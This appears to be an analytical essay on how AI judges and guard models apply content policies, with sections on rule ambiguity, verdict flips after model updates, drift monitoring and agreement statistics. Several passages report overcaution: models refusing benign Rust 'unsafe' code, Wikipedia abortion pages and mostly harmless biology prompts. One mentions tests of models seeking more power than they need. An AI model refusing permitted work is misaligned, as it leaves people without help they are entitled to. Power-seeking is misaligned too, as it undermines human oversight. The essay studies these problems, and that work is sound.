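The Model Spec can support both sides of a disagreement between judges. In one case, a user asked for a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust to be rewritten in Gen-Z slang and emojis so that friends would find it more relatable. The model declined and suggested sharing the account as it was. Gemini rated this response as compliant because the Model Spec lets a model push back politely, like a conscientious employee, when a request goes against the user's interests. Claude rated it as non-compliant because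 the Model Spec also lets users transform text they supply, even on sensitive subjects. Both clauses plausibly apply. OpenAI could settle the case by adding a sentence about which clause takes priority, although some people would still disagree with its choice.

No judge was the strictest in every case. Claude objected to a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, while o3 accepted it. o3 objected to a sample formula for assessing loans because it had no disclaimer about financial advice, while Claude accepted it.

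Some failures have nothing to do with unclear rules. Several large models refused to write code using "unsafe" types in the programming language Rust, where the word is a technical term. In *BMMS* (2026), Rhodes and Singer tested models against their developers' published rules and found that GPT-4o, one of the five models above, failed 70.7% of the firm obligations that the Model Spec places on it. The two Claude models failed none and 9.1% of theirs. The test left out rules that the researchers could check only by requesting prohibited content, so it provides little evidence about harm. Changing the judge also moved a model's overall score by as much as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. Still, ambiguity alone probably doesn't explain a failure rate of 70.7%.

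### Measuring ambiguity with a panel

Lawyers have long dealt with rules that reasonable people read differently. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) borrows their methods. It uses an imagined panel of reasonable interpreters, each of whom sticks to the text, has a recognised basis for their reading and reasons consistently. The more the panel disagrees about a case, the more ambiguous the rule is for that case.

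They measure the split by its entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the share of the panel that gives each verdict. If ten interpreters split 5–5, each share is 0.5 and the entropy is 1, the maximum for two verdicts. If they split 9–1, the entropy is (0.9 × 0.152) + (0.1 × 3.322) ≈ 0.47, almost half the maximum. If they all agree, it is 0. A middling average entropy can therefore come from many lopsided splits or from fewer even ones.

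He et al. took 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023 and had five open models judge whether chatbot replies in real conversations complied with each one. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a reply must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of conversations. The five models included two generations each of Qwen and Gemma, so some of the disagreement may be between generations of the same model family.

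Much of this disagreement is probably about whether the rule applies at all, rather than about harm. Most people ask chatbots for help with ordinary tasks, and it is hard to say whether a soup recipe indicates a desire for humanity's benefit. One model may decide that the recipe breaks the rule because it expresses no such desire, and another that it complies because nothing in it suggests otherwise. The rule's author could settle this by adding a sentence on whether the rule covers such responses.

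### Two remedies from law

The first remedy is to tell the judges how to read the rule. He and colleagues wrote 12 reading instructions based on legal practice. One is to read the text narrowly, another is to read it broadly in light of its purpose, and the rest cover more specific points. They tried each instruction on the five rules that had divided the models most. Entropy was highest or nearly highest on all five when the judges had no instruction. Many instructions helped with a rule about not making assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the one about humanity's benefit.

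When narrow and broad readings of a rule led to opposite verdicts, the researchers also checked which reading matched the verdict each model gave without instructions. All five models leaned towards broad readings overall, some more than others, but most leaned towards narrow readings of a rule against toxicity, racism and sexism. A new version that leaned differently could therefore flip verdicts even if nobody had changed the rule.

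The second remedy is to rewrite the rule. A small language model proposed revisions, and a larger one, Qwen 2.5 32B, judged conversations under each revision 12 times, once with each reading instruction. The process kept the revisions with the least disagreement. Another variant trained the small model to write such revisions and penalised it for straying too far from the original text. The table shows the best results on 5,000 new conversations.

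| Original: a reply must... | Revised: a reply must... | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty | "not promote or condone" them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| "respect" everyone's privacy, property and other rights | "not infringe upon" them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| "respect" freedom of thought, expression and religion | contain nothing that "violates" it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
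| "minimize overall threats to humanity" | "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| "minimize long-term risks for humanity" | "prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks to humanity" | 0.337 | 0.016 |

An average of 0.413 is equivalent to one of the 12 readings differing from the other 11 in every conversation. The average after the revision is equivalent to this happening in about 8% of conversations.

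The first three revisions probably work by removing the question of whether the rule applies. A soup recipe arguably breaks the original rule because it doesn't oppose torture, but it clearly satisfies the revision because it doesn't promote torture. The revision is useful but weaker, since a reply that describes torture neutrally might satisfy it and still break the original. Most of the seven people who compared the selected revisions with the originals saw no substantial change of meaning, though He and colleagues accept that revisions can change a rule's meaning and may not match what its author intended.

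The last two revisions are harder to explain, since "prioritize actions that reduce global risks" seems just as vague as the original. The 12 readings may now agree without the rule being any clearer to a person. All 12 come from one model, so a different model, or the next Qwen, might read the new wording differently.

Borderline cases could remain even where average disagreement is close to zero. In theory, He and colleagues aim to minimise disagreement on the most divisive case, but in their experiments they minimised the average. With an average of 0.033 over 5,000 conversations, the readings could still split evenly on about 165 of them.

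### The case against forcing an answer

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, object to treating such disagreement as noise. They argue that when the panel splits over what benefits humanity, the split shows that several moral positions are defensible and that whoever applies the rule must choose between them. A model makes that choice without anyone seeing it, and its verdict looks like a neutral application of the rule. They call this ambiguity collapse. Getting every model to agree would not solve the problem, and could make it worse by suggesting that only one reading was ever possible.

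Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of a school district in Iowa that had to remove library books depicting "sex acts" and used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue. The Bible contains passages that could count as such depictions. A "yes" or "no" from the model hides that the book was a hard case and the reasons on each side. People make such choices too, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that a model makes them on a much larger scale, that users tend to treat its output as final, and that there is often no identifiable author or appeal procedure.

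Moderators have to decide whether a post stays up or comes down, and leaving it up while people debate the meaning of "hate" is also a decision. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to choose one reading to be useful. Human moderators aren't always more open about their reasons than models are. Meta's moderators recorded none when they removed and restored the Arabic post about slurs.

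But a platform can decide a case and still record that it was contested. It could label a post harmful and note that another reading of the rule would have allowed it, or use a third label such as Qwen3Guard's "controversial". Gur-Arieh and colleagues also describe a system that judges each case under several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts conflict, the system sends the case to the people who write the policy. This takes more work than a single verdict, but the company also learns which sentences need revision.

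Disagreements between model versions can also reveal cases that a written rule leaves open. If the old model labels a post safe, the new one labels it harmful, and the rule hasn't changed, the company has a reason to check whether the rule supports both labels. Without the disagreement, it might never have noticed that the old model's label reflected only one possible reading of the rule.

### Whether guard models follow their own policies

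Reclaimed slurs are a good test of whether a model applies its written policy or just reacts to a word. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested nine systems (four guard models or moderation endpoints, four general language models and Perspective API) on 300 posts, each containing an anti-Black, anti-gay or sexist slur. For each post, at least five members of the relevant community had judged whether the slur was reclaimed or derogatory.

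The systems agreed poorly with the community's majority verdict, with kappas from −0.10 to 0.30. Always answering "reclaimed" would have been right for about 59% of the posts, and none of the nine systems did better than that without extra guidance. Agreement was worst for the anti-Black slur, where nearly every kappa was negative.

Part of the gap comes from missing information. The human annotators were told to assume that the author belonged to the group in question. The basic test didn't give the systems this information, and without it a reclaimed slur can look exactly like an insult. A kappa near zero therefore doesn't show that a system would misjudge a post if it were given information about the author.

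A system that breaks its own policy is harder to excuse. Llama Guard 3 defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanizes people because of sensitive personal characteristics. Chance and Chang argue that reclaimed slurs do neither, yet Llama Guard flagged many posts that used them, nearly always as hate. It gave largely the same categories to reclaimed and derogatory uses, which suggests that it was reacting to the word itself.

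For other systems, the policy is too unclear to tell whether they broke it. ShieldGemma's policy lists racial slurs as a violation but permits positive references to protected groups, and a reclaimed slur can be both a slur and a positive reference. WildGuard flagged every post containing a reclaimed slur, but its documentation doesn't define its hate speech category. Its developers also built it to check requests to chatbots, not social media posts.

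Chance and Chang then added a sentence to ShieldGemma's policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. The model identified reclaimed uses more accurately, with its F1 score rising from 0.45 to 0.64. But its estimated probability of a violation also fell for derogatory posts, by 0.06 on average, compared with 0.13 for reclaimed ones. For the anti-Black slur, the two falls were almost equal, at 0.13 and 0.15, and for the sexist slur, the probability fell more for derogatory posts than for reclaimed ones.

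The new sentence therefore worked partly like a higher threshold. An average fall of 0.13 changes a label only if the post's original score was between 0.50 and 0.63, so posts that ShieldGemma scored far from 0.50 kept their labels regardless of the new wording. Among the general models, adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use made GPT-4o and Gemma 2 more accurate but Llama 3 less accurate. A company that clarifies its rule should check that the right verdicts change, because a fall in flags could also mean that the model is missing more insults.

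### Deciding by precedent

Another approach replaces the written definition with past decisions. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, developed at the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu. One model summarises each post in a fixed format that keeps its most telling phrases, and another converts the summary into a list of numbers. The system uses these numbers to find the 16 most similar posts among those that moderators have already labelled.

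Each of the 16 cases counts as one vote if it is similar enough to the new post. Every case has its own similarity threshold, which is higher for cases where the risk is only implied. For example, if five cases fall below their thresholds and the other 11 split seven to four in favor of "safe", the system labels the post safe. If no case is similar enough, the system sends the post to a person.

Moderators change the policy by relabelling the affected cases, without changing the models. Lu and colleagues built a test from 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women, which 20 expert moderators had sorted into four levels of risk. A revised policy with new exemptions changed the correct label for 10,000 of the posts. The researchers set aside 5,000 of the posts for testing, and the table shows the average share of test posts at each level that a system labelled correctly.

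| System | Original policy | Revised policy |
|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Class-RAG, a trained classifier that also looks up examples | 78.6% | 66.1% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 76.6% | 65.6% |

The comparison is probably better evidence about updating than about precedents. A system that was right about 77% of the time and kept applying the old policy would be right on a little over 60% of the posts after a fifth of the labels changed. The two rival systems scored only slightly better, so they seem to have adjusted little to the revision. This is surprising for Class-RAG, because its library of examples can also be edited.

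Updating CaseLaw also takes work. Its library held 40,000 cases, so if the revision affected a fifth of them, moderators had to relabel about 8,000. They also had to keep reviewing their labels until they agreed on more than 95% of the samples checked. The system's apparent certainty depends on people having already settled many of the borderline cases.

CaseLaw is very stable as long as the platform keeps the same two models. When Lu and colleagues ran it five times on another 5,000 posts, the five most similar cases it retrieved for each post never changed. When GPT-6.1-sol wrote the summaries instead, those cases changed for 11.6% of safe posts and 7.6% of unsafe ones. If the platform replaces either model, a post may therefore match different precedents and receive a different verdict.

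Precedents also partly answer the objection from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who themselves suggest reasoning from examples. A user who appeals can see which earlier decisions counted against the post, and the library stores the reasons for each. The system still returns a single label, so the user can't tell that a vote was close unless the platform shows the count.

### Announced changes and unexplained ones

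When a model's answer flips because its developer deliberately changed the policy, the flip is not a sign of instability. OpenAI announced such a change with GPT-5 in August 2025. Earlier models had learned either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that this works badly when the intent is unclear and a general answer would be safe but a detailed one could help someone cause harm. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework, which could be for a display, a school project or a bomb. GPT-5's training focused instead on whether the answer itself is safe. OpenAI reports that this made the model safer and more helpful than o3, which had refusal-based training.

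The announcement predicts fewer outright refusals, especially of requests with both innocent and dangerous uses. Consistent with that, Ford and colleagues found that GPT's stock refusals nearly disappeared. The announcement doesn't explain why GPT-5 began refusing Wikipedia pages on abortion a few weeks after its release. It also gives no reason for a harm verdict to change, because the question about fireworks is as risky as before and only how the model should respond has changed.

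Anthropic's change is harder to date. In January 2026 the company published a new constitution for Claude. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) describes it as a move from rigid rules to reasoning from principles, with a few firm bans, such as one on helping to make biological weapons. *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that Anthropic made the change partly because Claude had struggled to apply the old guidelines to new situations. But Anthropic had already used the new constitution to train Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) recounts how a user got that model to reproduce the text weeks before its official publication. Users could therefore have noticed a change in Claude's refusals that December, before any announcement explained it.

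Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is also limited in scope. It covers general-access models and says that some specialised ones don't fully fit it. It governs how Claude should behave, not how a platform should define hate speech. If a platform uses Claude to apply its own rule and the verdicts change after an update, the platform's rule is still the same, whatever Anthropic has announced, and people whose posts are removed have no explanation for the change.

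An announced change can therefore explain a flip only if it covers that kind of item and would move the verdict in that direction. When Meta took "tugeges" off its list of slurs, comments it had removed only for using that word should have come back. If comments containing other slurs had also come back, the new list would not have explained why.

Researchers can count both kinds of flip with a benchmark like the one Lu and colleagues built, because it records which labels a policy revision should change. Suppose a platform revises its policy and updates its model at the same time, and verdicts flip on 9,000 of the 10,000 posts whose labels should change and on 2,000 of the 40,000 whose labels shouldn't. The overall flip rate is 22%, close to the 20% that the new policy requires, but the model has missed 1,000 required changes and made 2,000 unnecessary ones.

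## How much instability should cause alarm

Researchers and companies don't appear to have agreed on how many harm verdicts a new version may flip. The closest figures are conventions from related problems. Zhang and Yang advise recalibrating a new judge of research proposals if it moves more than 10% of them across a cut-off, a figure they admit they set by convention. Kaplan treated a change of up to five percentage points in a model's behaviour as no effect when planning the experiments in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. Neither figure is based on evidence about how flipped verdicts affect people. The other candidates are kappa cut-offs that researchers proposed long before language models existed.

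### Cut-offs for kappa

The best-known scale comes from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. They called a kappa of up to 0.20 "slight" agreement, 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". In their example, two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, sorted patients' records into four classes, from certain to doubtful multiple sclerosis. They chose the same class for 43% of the 149 Winnipeg patients and 48% of the 69 New Orleans patients, which gives kappas of about 0.21 and 0.30, both "fair". Landis and Koch called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing this one example.

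Krippendorff's stricter cut-offs come from content analysis, in which people sort texts into categories under written instructions. *Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through Inter-Coder Agreement* (2020) gives the usual version, in which alpha should be at least 0.667 before anyone draws conclusions from the data, and 0.80 is evidence that the coding is reliable. But according to *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, Krippendorff also said that the acceptable level depends entirely on what the coding is for. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* gives the same warning about kappa.

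*The Quick Red Fox gets the best Data Driven Classroom Interviews* (2025), a manual for education researchers, reports recommended cut-offs from 0.4 to 0.8. It advises a high cut-off when the definitions leave no room for judgement and mistakes have serious consequences, and accepts a lower one when the truth is uncertain. Borderline harm verdicts require judgement, which supports a lower cut-off, but mistakes can also have serious consequences, which supports a higher one.

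An update's rating can also depend heavily on which items are counted. In the earlier example of a guard model that changed 40 of 1,000 verdicts, agreement was "substantial" for the whole set (0.78) and "slight" for the 100 borderline items (0.20). *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) warns that these bands are unreliable when one category dominates, as "safe" does on most platforms.

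These cut-offs also assume coders who are more independent than two versions of a model. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, Krippendorff says coders should work independently and share only their written instructions and ordinary qualifications. Choosing close acquaintances, or training coders thoroughly without documenting it, produces deceptively high agreement. Two versions trained by one company on much the same data resemble such coders, so an alpha of 0.80 between them is less impressive than the same alpha between independent coders.

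Researchers also use these cut-offs to decide whether a dataset is good enough to analyze. Occasional errors may cancel out in an average, but that doesn't help a person whose post is wrongly removed.

### Forty flips in a hundred

Suppose a platform has a fixed list of 100 borderline posts, and the old version of its guard model labels 50 of them harmful. When the platform runs the old version again, 12 labels change. When it runs the new version, 40 labels change, 30 from harmful to safe and 10 from safe to harmful.

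The excess over the rerun baseline is 28 percentage points. With only 100 posts, the true excess could plausibly be anywhere from about 16 to 40 points, but chance alone is very unlikely to explain it.

McNemar's test checks whether the flips favor one direction. If the update had made the model neither stricter nor more lenient on these posts, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. With *b* flips towards "safe" and *c* towards "harmful", the test statistic is

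(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (30 − 10)² / 40 = 10

The new version labels 30 of the posts harmful, where the old version labelled 50. Chance would produce a difference this large only about 0.2% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.002), so the new version is more lenient on posts like these.

The table compares this result with an even split of the same 40 flips.

| | 30 towards "safe", 10 towards "harmful" | 20 each way |
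|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 40% | 40% |
| Excess over reruns | 28 points | 28 points |
| Posts labelled harmful, old and new | 50, 30 | 50, 50 |
| Kappa | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| McNemar's statistic | 10 | 0 |
| *p* | about 0.002 | 1 |

Kappa and the flip rate are identical in the two columns, so a limit on either would flag both changes or neither. The number of posts labelled harmful shows only the lopsided change.

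A high *p* value doesn't show that an update has no direction. With 40 flips, a split of 26 to 14 gives a statistic of 3.6 and a *p* of about 0.06. That misses the usual 5% standard, even though 12 fewer posts would be removed.

Subtracting the rerun baseline can also hide a change. Suppose the old version labels a post harmful half the time and the new version always labels it harmful. Two runs of the old version disagree about this post half the time, and so do the old and new versions, so the subtraction gives zero. Rerunning the new version too would reveal the change, because its baseline for that post is zero while the old version's is one half.

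### Four yardsticks

The rerun baseline is the natural place to start because it shows how many verdicts would have flipped if the platform had changed nothing. But it measures noise, not how much error is acceptable, and an erratic old model makes almost any replacement look good. If the old version's reruns had flipped 38 posts instead of 12, the same 40 flips would count as an excess of two instead of 28. The platform should therefore publish the baseline next to the excess, because a baseline of 38 is alarming in itself.

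The baseline can also be too strict. A model that runs with very little randomness hardly ever changes its verdict on a repeated case, but retraining it under the same rules would still change some verdicts. Gomez and colleagues found that about 7% or 8% of toxicity labels changed between copies of a classifier that differed only in their random seed. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) measures this kind of noise by training one extra copy on a resampled version of the data. On eight scientific datasets, disagreement between two such copies was a better guide than one model's uncertainty to which predictions retraining would change. The developer of a guard model could train an extra copy in this way, but a platform that rents the model can't.

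Human disagreement would set a much looser limit, and it is more useful for deciding which flips to look at first. In the DICES data, a man and a woman picked at random gave different answers on about 43% of the conversations. If a new model version could change verdicts as often as replacing one reasonable person with another, 40 flips in 100 would be acceptable. But on posts that divide people evenly, two random people disagree half the time, so even a guard model that tossed a coin would pass, since it would flip half of its verdicts between runs. The limit would therefore be loosest on the posts where the model's judgement matters most.

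A third possibility is to compare the update with harmless rewording. If replacing a few words in a post changes the verdict as often as a new version does, the update may add little to the unpredictability people already live with. But frequent flips from rewording are themselves a fault, which makes them a poor standard for new versions. In Pinneri and Louizos's tests, rewording flipped between 24% and 83% of guard models' middling verdicts, which is a reason to fix those models. That figure also depends on the number of paraphrases, so a platform making this comparison should set one version change against one paraphrase per post. Even then, a version flip gives users a different answer to the same words, whereas they can respond to a paraphrase flip by trying different ones.

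Cost is closest to what people care about. Let *q* be the share of people who call a post harmful, and treat it as the chance that the post is harmful. Let *m* be the cost of leaving a harmful post up and *r* the cost of removing a harmless one. Changing the verdict from "harmful" to "safe" then changes the expected cost by

*qm* − (1 − *q*)*r*

and changing it from "safe" to "harmful" has the opposite effect. Suppose all 100 posts split people evenly. If leaving up harm is three times as bad as removing something harmless (*m* = 3, *r* = 1), each flip towards "safe" adds 1 to the cost and each flip towards "harmful" subtracts 1. The update with 30 flips one way and 10 the other therefore makes things worse by 20. If removing harmless posts is three times as bad, the same update makes things better by 20.

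People who disagree about whether a post is harmful will often disagree about *m* and *r* as well, so the calculation doesn't settle their disagreement. It also scores the 20–20 split as zero, whatever the values of *m* and *r*. If unpredictability is itself bad for users, the calculation needs a separate term for it.

Reporting the two kinds of error separately is one way to avoid arguing about a single total. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) does this for 79 accepted updates to safety classifiers. The share of harmful content that the classifier caught rose in 44 updates and fell in eight. The share of harmless content that it blocked rose in 25 and fell in 12, but never rose by as much as one percentage point. A company can use such figures to decide whether catching more harmful content is worth blocking more harmless content. But each check used 300 labelled items, and for borderline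 posts the company would first have to decide which labels to count as correct.

Of these yardsticks, reruns are the best for telling whether an update changed anything, and the consequences of a change are the best for judging whether it matters. Disagreement among people and changes in a model's answers when cases are reworded can help interpret a result, but they would allow too much instability if used as limits.

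### Which verdicts flip

The overall flip rate can hide instability concentrated in one group or subject. Suppose 25 of the 100 posts contain reclaimed slurs, and 20 of the 40 flips fall on them. The flip rate is then 80% for those posts and 27% for the rest. People who write such posts face twice the 40% rate that the platform sees overall.

Verdicts in one group of posts may change often even if the update didn't affect that group more than others. Verdicts on posts with reclaimed slurs, for example, may already have varied between runs of the old version, so the platform should compare each group with its own rerun baseline. It should also decide beforehand which groups to examine. If it tests 20 groups at the 5% level, it can expect about one false alarm even when nothing has changed.

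A flip on a clear case deserves more alarm than a flip on a borderline one, because nobody can defend both verdicts. Flips on clear cases can also be more numerous. If a platform gets a million posts a day and 99% are clear, a 1% flip rate on the clear posts changes 9,900 verdicts, while a 40% flip rate on the borderline posts changes 4,000. The biology prompts that Claude Opus 4.7 newly refused were mostly benign, so an update can go wrong mainly on easy cases.

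Checking that accuracy has stayed the same doesn't rule out changes in which posts a system acts on. Suppose the system sorts posts into categories but acts only when its confidence in the top category passes a threshold. *Lottery Tickets Are Not Deployment Tickets* (2026) proves that for any flip rate, someone could construct an altered model that moves that share of items across the threshold but keeps every item's top category, and therefore the model's accuracy, the same.

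The same paper shows that such flips happen either because an item's confidence was already close to the threshold or because the new model changed it by a lot. If the threshold stayed the same, a post that used to score far from it can flip only if the model's assessment of it changed a lot. A few flips of this kind may therefore deserve more investigation than dozens among posts that scored 0.49 or 0.51.

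The 30 flips towards "safe" would be reassuring if they all involved reclaimed slurs and the platform had just announced that it would permit such slurs. An explanation offered afterwards is much weaker, since anyone who looks through 40 flips for a pattern will probably find one that fits some of them. A company should have to account for the flips that no policy change explains.

### Knowing how small a change a test can detect

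A platform that finds no change after an update may have tested too few posts to detect one. If the model's verdict changes on none of 100 posts, the true rate of change could still be as high as about 3%. Kaplan applies this sort of reasoning to tests of a model's behaviour, drawing on how laboratories check a scale before trusting it.

The method begins with a null test, in which the same model answers every question twice, so any difference between the two sets of answers is noise. Across 40 model configurations, the two sets typically differed by about three percentage points on questions about whether a model seeks more power or resources than it needs. Only two of the 40 differences were statistically significant, the number expected by chance.

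To check that the test could detect changes caused by harmful training data, Kaplan trained two small open models on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful from none to all. The test detected the changes, but a single score across seven kinds of behaviour would have missed them. In a preliminary run, that overall score fell by 2.6 points, well within the noise, while the score for self-interest fell by about 18 points.

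When the test finds no change, Kaplan reports how large a change it could have missed. A model whose training advice was 75% harmful seemed unaffected when it was allowed to reason before answering, and the test could limit any change in self-interest to three points either way. With reasoning switched off, the same model scored 30 points lower, so such a limit applies only to the settings tested. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions. Kaplan's 35 harmful requests could reliably detect only changes of at least 11 to 23 points.

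Kaplan's study didn't test borderline cases, because it kept only questions whose right answer was "one no reasonable reviewer would dispute". It also didn't test updates by a provider. But the null test and the bounds don't depend on a correct answer, so researchers could use them for disputed posts by counting how often a model says "harmful". For a known dose, they could raise a threshold by a set amount. They would also have to count flips post by post, because Kaplan measures the net change in a rate, which would be zero if equal numbers of posts flipped in each direction.

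### An audit before replacing a judge

Zhang and Yang propose a check that needs fewer calls, about 200, for a company that is about to replace an LLM judge. Both versions score the same anchors, which are items chosen in advance for comparing judges. Their anchors were 48 research proposals: 12 sound, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary. The check then tests for the three ways a judge can change, starting with the most serious.

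| Question | Trigger | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Has the new judge stopped telling items apart? | More than half of its scores are the same, or sound and flawed items differ by less than 0.30 standard deviations | Don't use it |
| Has the order changed? | The versions' rankings match less well than either version's rankings match on a rerun | Score everything again, or keep the old judge |
| Has only the scale moved? | More than 10% of items cross the cut-off | Recalibrate |

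Zhang and Yang chose these triggers after seeing much of their data, then tested them on new pairs of judges. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, 12.5% of the anchors crossed the cut-off, and the audit correctly recommended recalibration. But 33% crossed in the larger set of proposals, so the audit badly underestimated the size of the change, though it identified the kind correctly. For Gemma, the audit overestimated the shift in strictness, putting it at nearly three times the shift in the larger set.

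The small number of anchors is part of the problem. Four crossings out of 48 anchors is 8.3% and five is 10.4%, so one item can decide the result. Zhang and Yang recommend checking a larger set whenever a figure is close to its trigger.

A platform would need to change the triggers before using them for harm verdicts. The check for identical scores works only if the platform can see the scores behind the labels, because a guard model that returns only two labels always gives one of them to at least half the items. The 10% trigger also doesn't account for verdicts that change when the same version is rerun. In the example of 100 borderline posts, the old version flipped 12 verdicts on a rerun, which would have set off the trigger even though nothing had changed.

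### Telling a changed judge from a changed chatbot

Some changes happen without warning after the audit is over. If an LLM judge scores a chatbot's replies every day and the average drops one week, either the chatbot has got worse or the judge has become stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates these explanations with anchors, which are old items that people labelled before the monitoring began. The current judge rescores one anchor after, say, every fifth new reply. A worse chatbot has no effect on the anchors, so if their scores move, the judge must have changed.

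Checking the anchors so often raises the risk of a false alarm, because a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm has another chance to be wrong each time someone repeats it. Li applied the usual approach, repeating such a test after every new score, to simulated streams in which nothing changed. It raised a false alarm in 75% of them.

Li's alternative is a kind of betting game. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and repeatedly bets some of it that the judge has changed. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever turning one unit into 100 is at most 1%. Li's main experiment had five quality ratings, each of which could move up or down, so the monitor ran ten games. If nothing has changed, the chance that any game reaches 100 is at most 10%, however long the monitoring lasts. Statisticians call this kind of guarantee "anytime-valid".

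A second set of bets tracks the chatbot's scores. If the anchors trigger an alarm first, or soon enough after the chatbot's scores do, the method attributes the alarm to the judge. If only the chatbot's scores trigger an alarm, or the anchors do so much later, it attributes the alarm to the chatbot.

Li tested this with a real change of judge, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash. With 200 anchors and a check after every fifth reply, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset, typically after 498 replies, and in 50 of 60 runs on another. With 50 anchors and a check after every twentieth reply, it detected the change in only four of 60 runs on each dataset. When Li instead gave the judge stricter instructions, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on the first dataset and wrongly attributed it to the chatbot in the other ten.

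The experiments used ratings of quality, but the method could also work well for borderline harm. It compares the judge's current distance from the human labels with its distance at the start, so it can detect a change even when a label is disputed. Its weakness is again that it tracks averages. If a judge flips 20 anchors each way, the average stays the same, and a platform would need to have stored the earlier verdict on each anchor to detect the change.

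Steady anchors don't show that the judge is still accurate, either. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) points out that an unchanged judge can start making new mistakes because the system it judges has changed. For example, a judge that was accurate on blunt refusals might mislabel a new chatbot's careful, general replies about dangerous subjects, and the old anchors wouldn't reveal this because they contain no such replies. The paper therefore recommends that people check a sample of current output at every release. Correcting for the judge's errors with rates measured on the previous version made comparisons worse on every dataset the paper used.

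### The case against prizing stability

Stability can't be the only goal, because a platform could avoid every flip by never updating its model. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* describes an update as a balance between fewer errors overall and the risk of new ones. Correcting an error always changes a verdict, so going from 80% to 90% accuracy requires flips on at least 10% of items. A company that capped flips at 5% would rule out that improvement.

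Borderline cases have no agreed answers to measure accuracy against, but the right way to treat them can still change. If a model had kept treating "tugeges" only as an ethnic insult after many Kenyans began using the word more broadly, its judgments would have been stable but increasingly out of date.

Successive versions of a model can repeat the same error. Krippendorff distinguishes stability (a coder repeats earlier decisions) from replicability (different coders reach the same decisions) and accuracy (decisions match a trusted standard), and ranks stability as the weakest evidence that data are reliable. A guard model that always removed reclaimed slurs, in every version, would have a flip rate of zero but would still be wrong to remove the Arabic post.

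Agreement can also make errors harder to escape. Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many organisations rely on the same model, or on models that make the same mistakes. Suppose five platforms each wrongly remove 10% of harmless posts. If their mistakes are independent, a harmless post has a one in 100,000 chance of being removed from all five. If they use the same model, the chance is one in ten. The average number of wrongful removals is the same, but with a shared model the same people have their posts removed everywhere. Asking the model again is unlikely to correct these errors, since Yang and colleagues found that taking several verdicts from one judge adds little when its errors are correlated.

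This last argument has less force against stable versions than it first seems. Monoculture means that different platforms agree at one time, and a platform can keep its own verdicts steady for years while its competitors apply different rules. A person excluded from one platform can then use another. Random flips within one platform help people only by chance. Someone may get a post through by trying again next month, and someone else may lose one that had always been allowed.

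### Fair notice and like treatment

The strongest reasons for stability concern what a platform owes the people it judges, and one of them is fair notice. People can follow a rule only if they can tell in advance what it forbids. The written rule is often unclear about borderline posts, so people learn from which posts stayed up before. If a new model version reverses those verdicts, someone can receive a strike for a post just like one the platform accepted a week earlier.

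A platform can become stricter on a subject and still give users fair notice by announcing the change in advance, giving examples, and not penalising people for posts that its old model allowed. This answers much of the complaint that stability blocks improvement, because the platform can still make any change it is willing to explain. But it can't give notice of flips it hasn't measured, which is a good reason to compare the old and new models before the new one goes live.

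The other reason is that similar cases should be treated alike. A software update doesn't justify treating two people differently when they post the same joke. The unfairness is more obvious if the platform introduces the new version gradually, because the same joke may then stay up for one user and be removed for another within the same hour.

Equal treatment does not always justify keeping an old model's verdicts. A platform that wrongly removes everyone's reclaimed slurs treats those users alike, but continuing to do so for the sake of consistency would only wrong more people. If the new verdict is better and the company can explain why, it should correct the mistake and preferably review the posts that the old model removed.

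That justification doesn't apply to the 20–20 split on posts that divide people evenly, because the new version matches public opinion no better than the old one did and no policy has changed. Forty people get a different answer from the one they had reason to expect, and nobody can justify the change to them.
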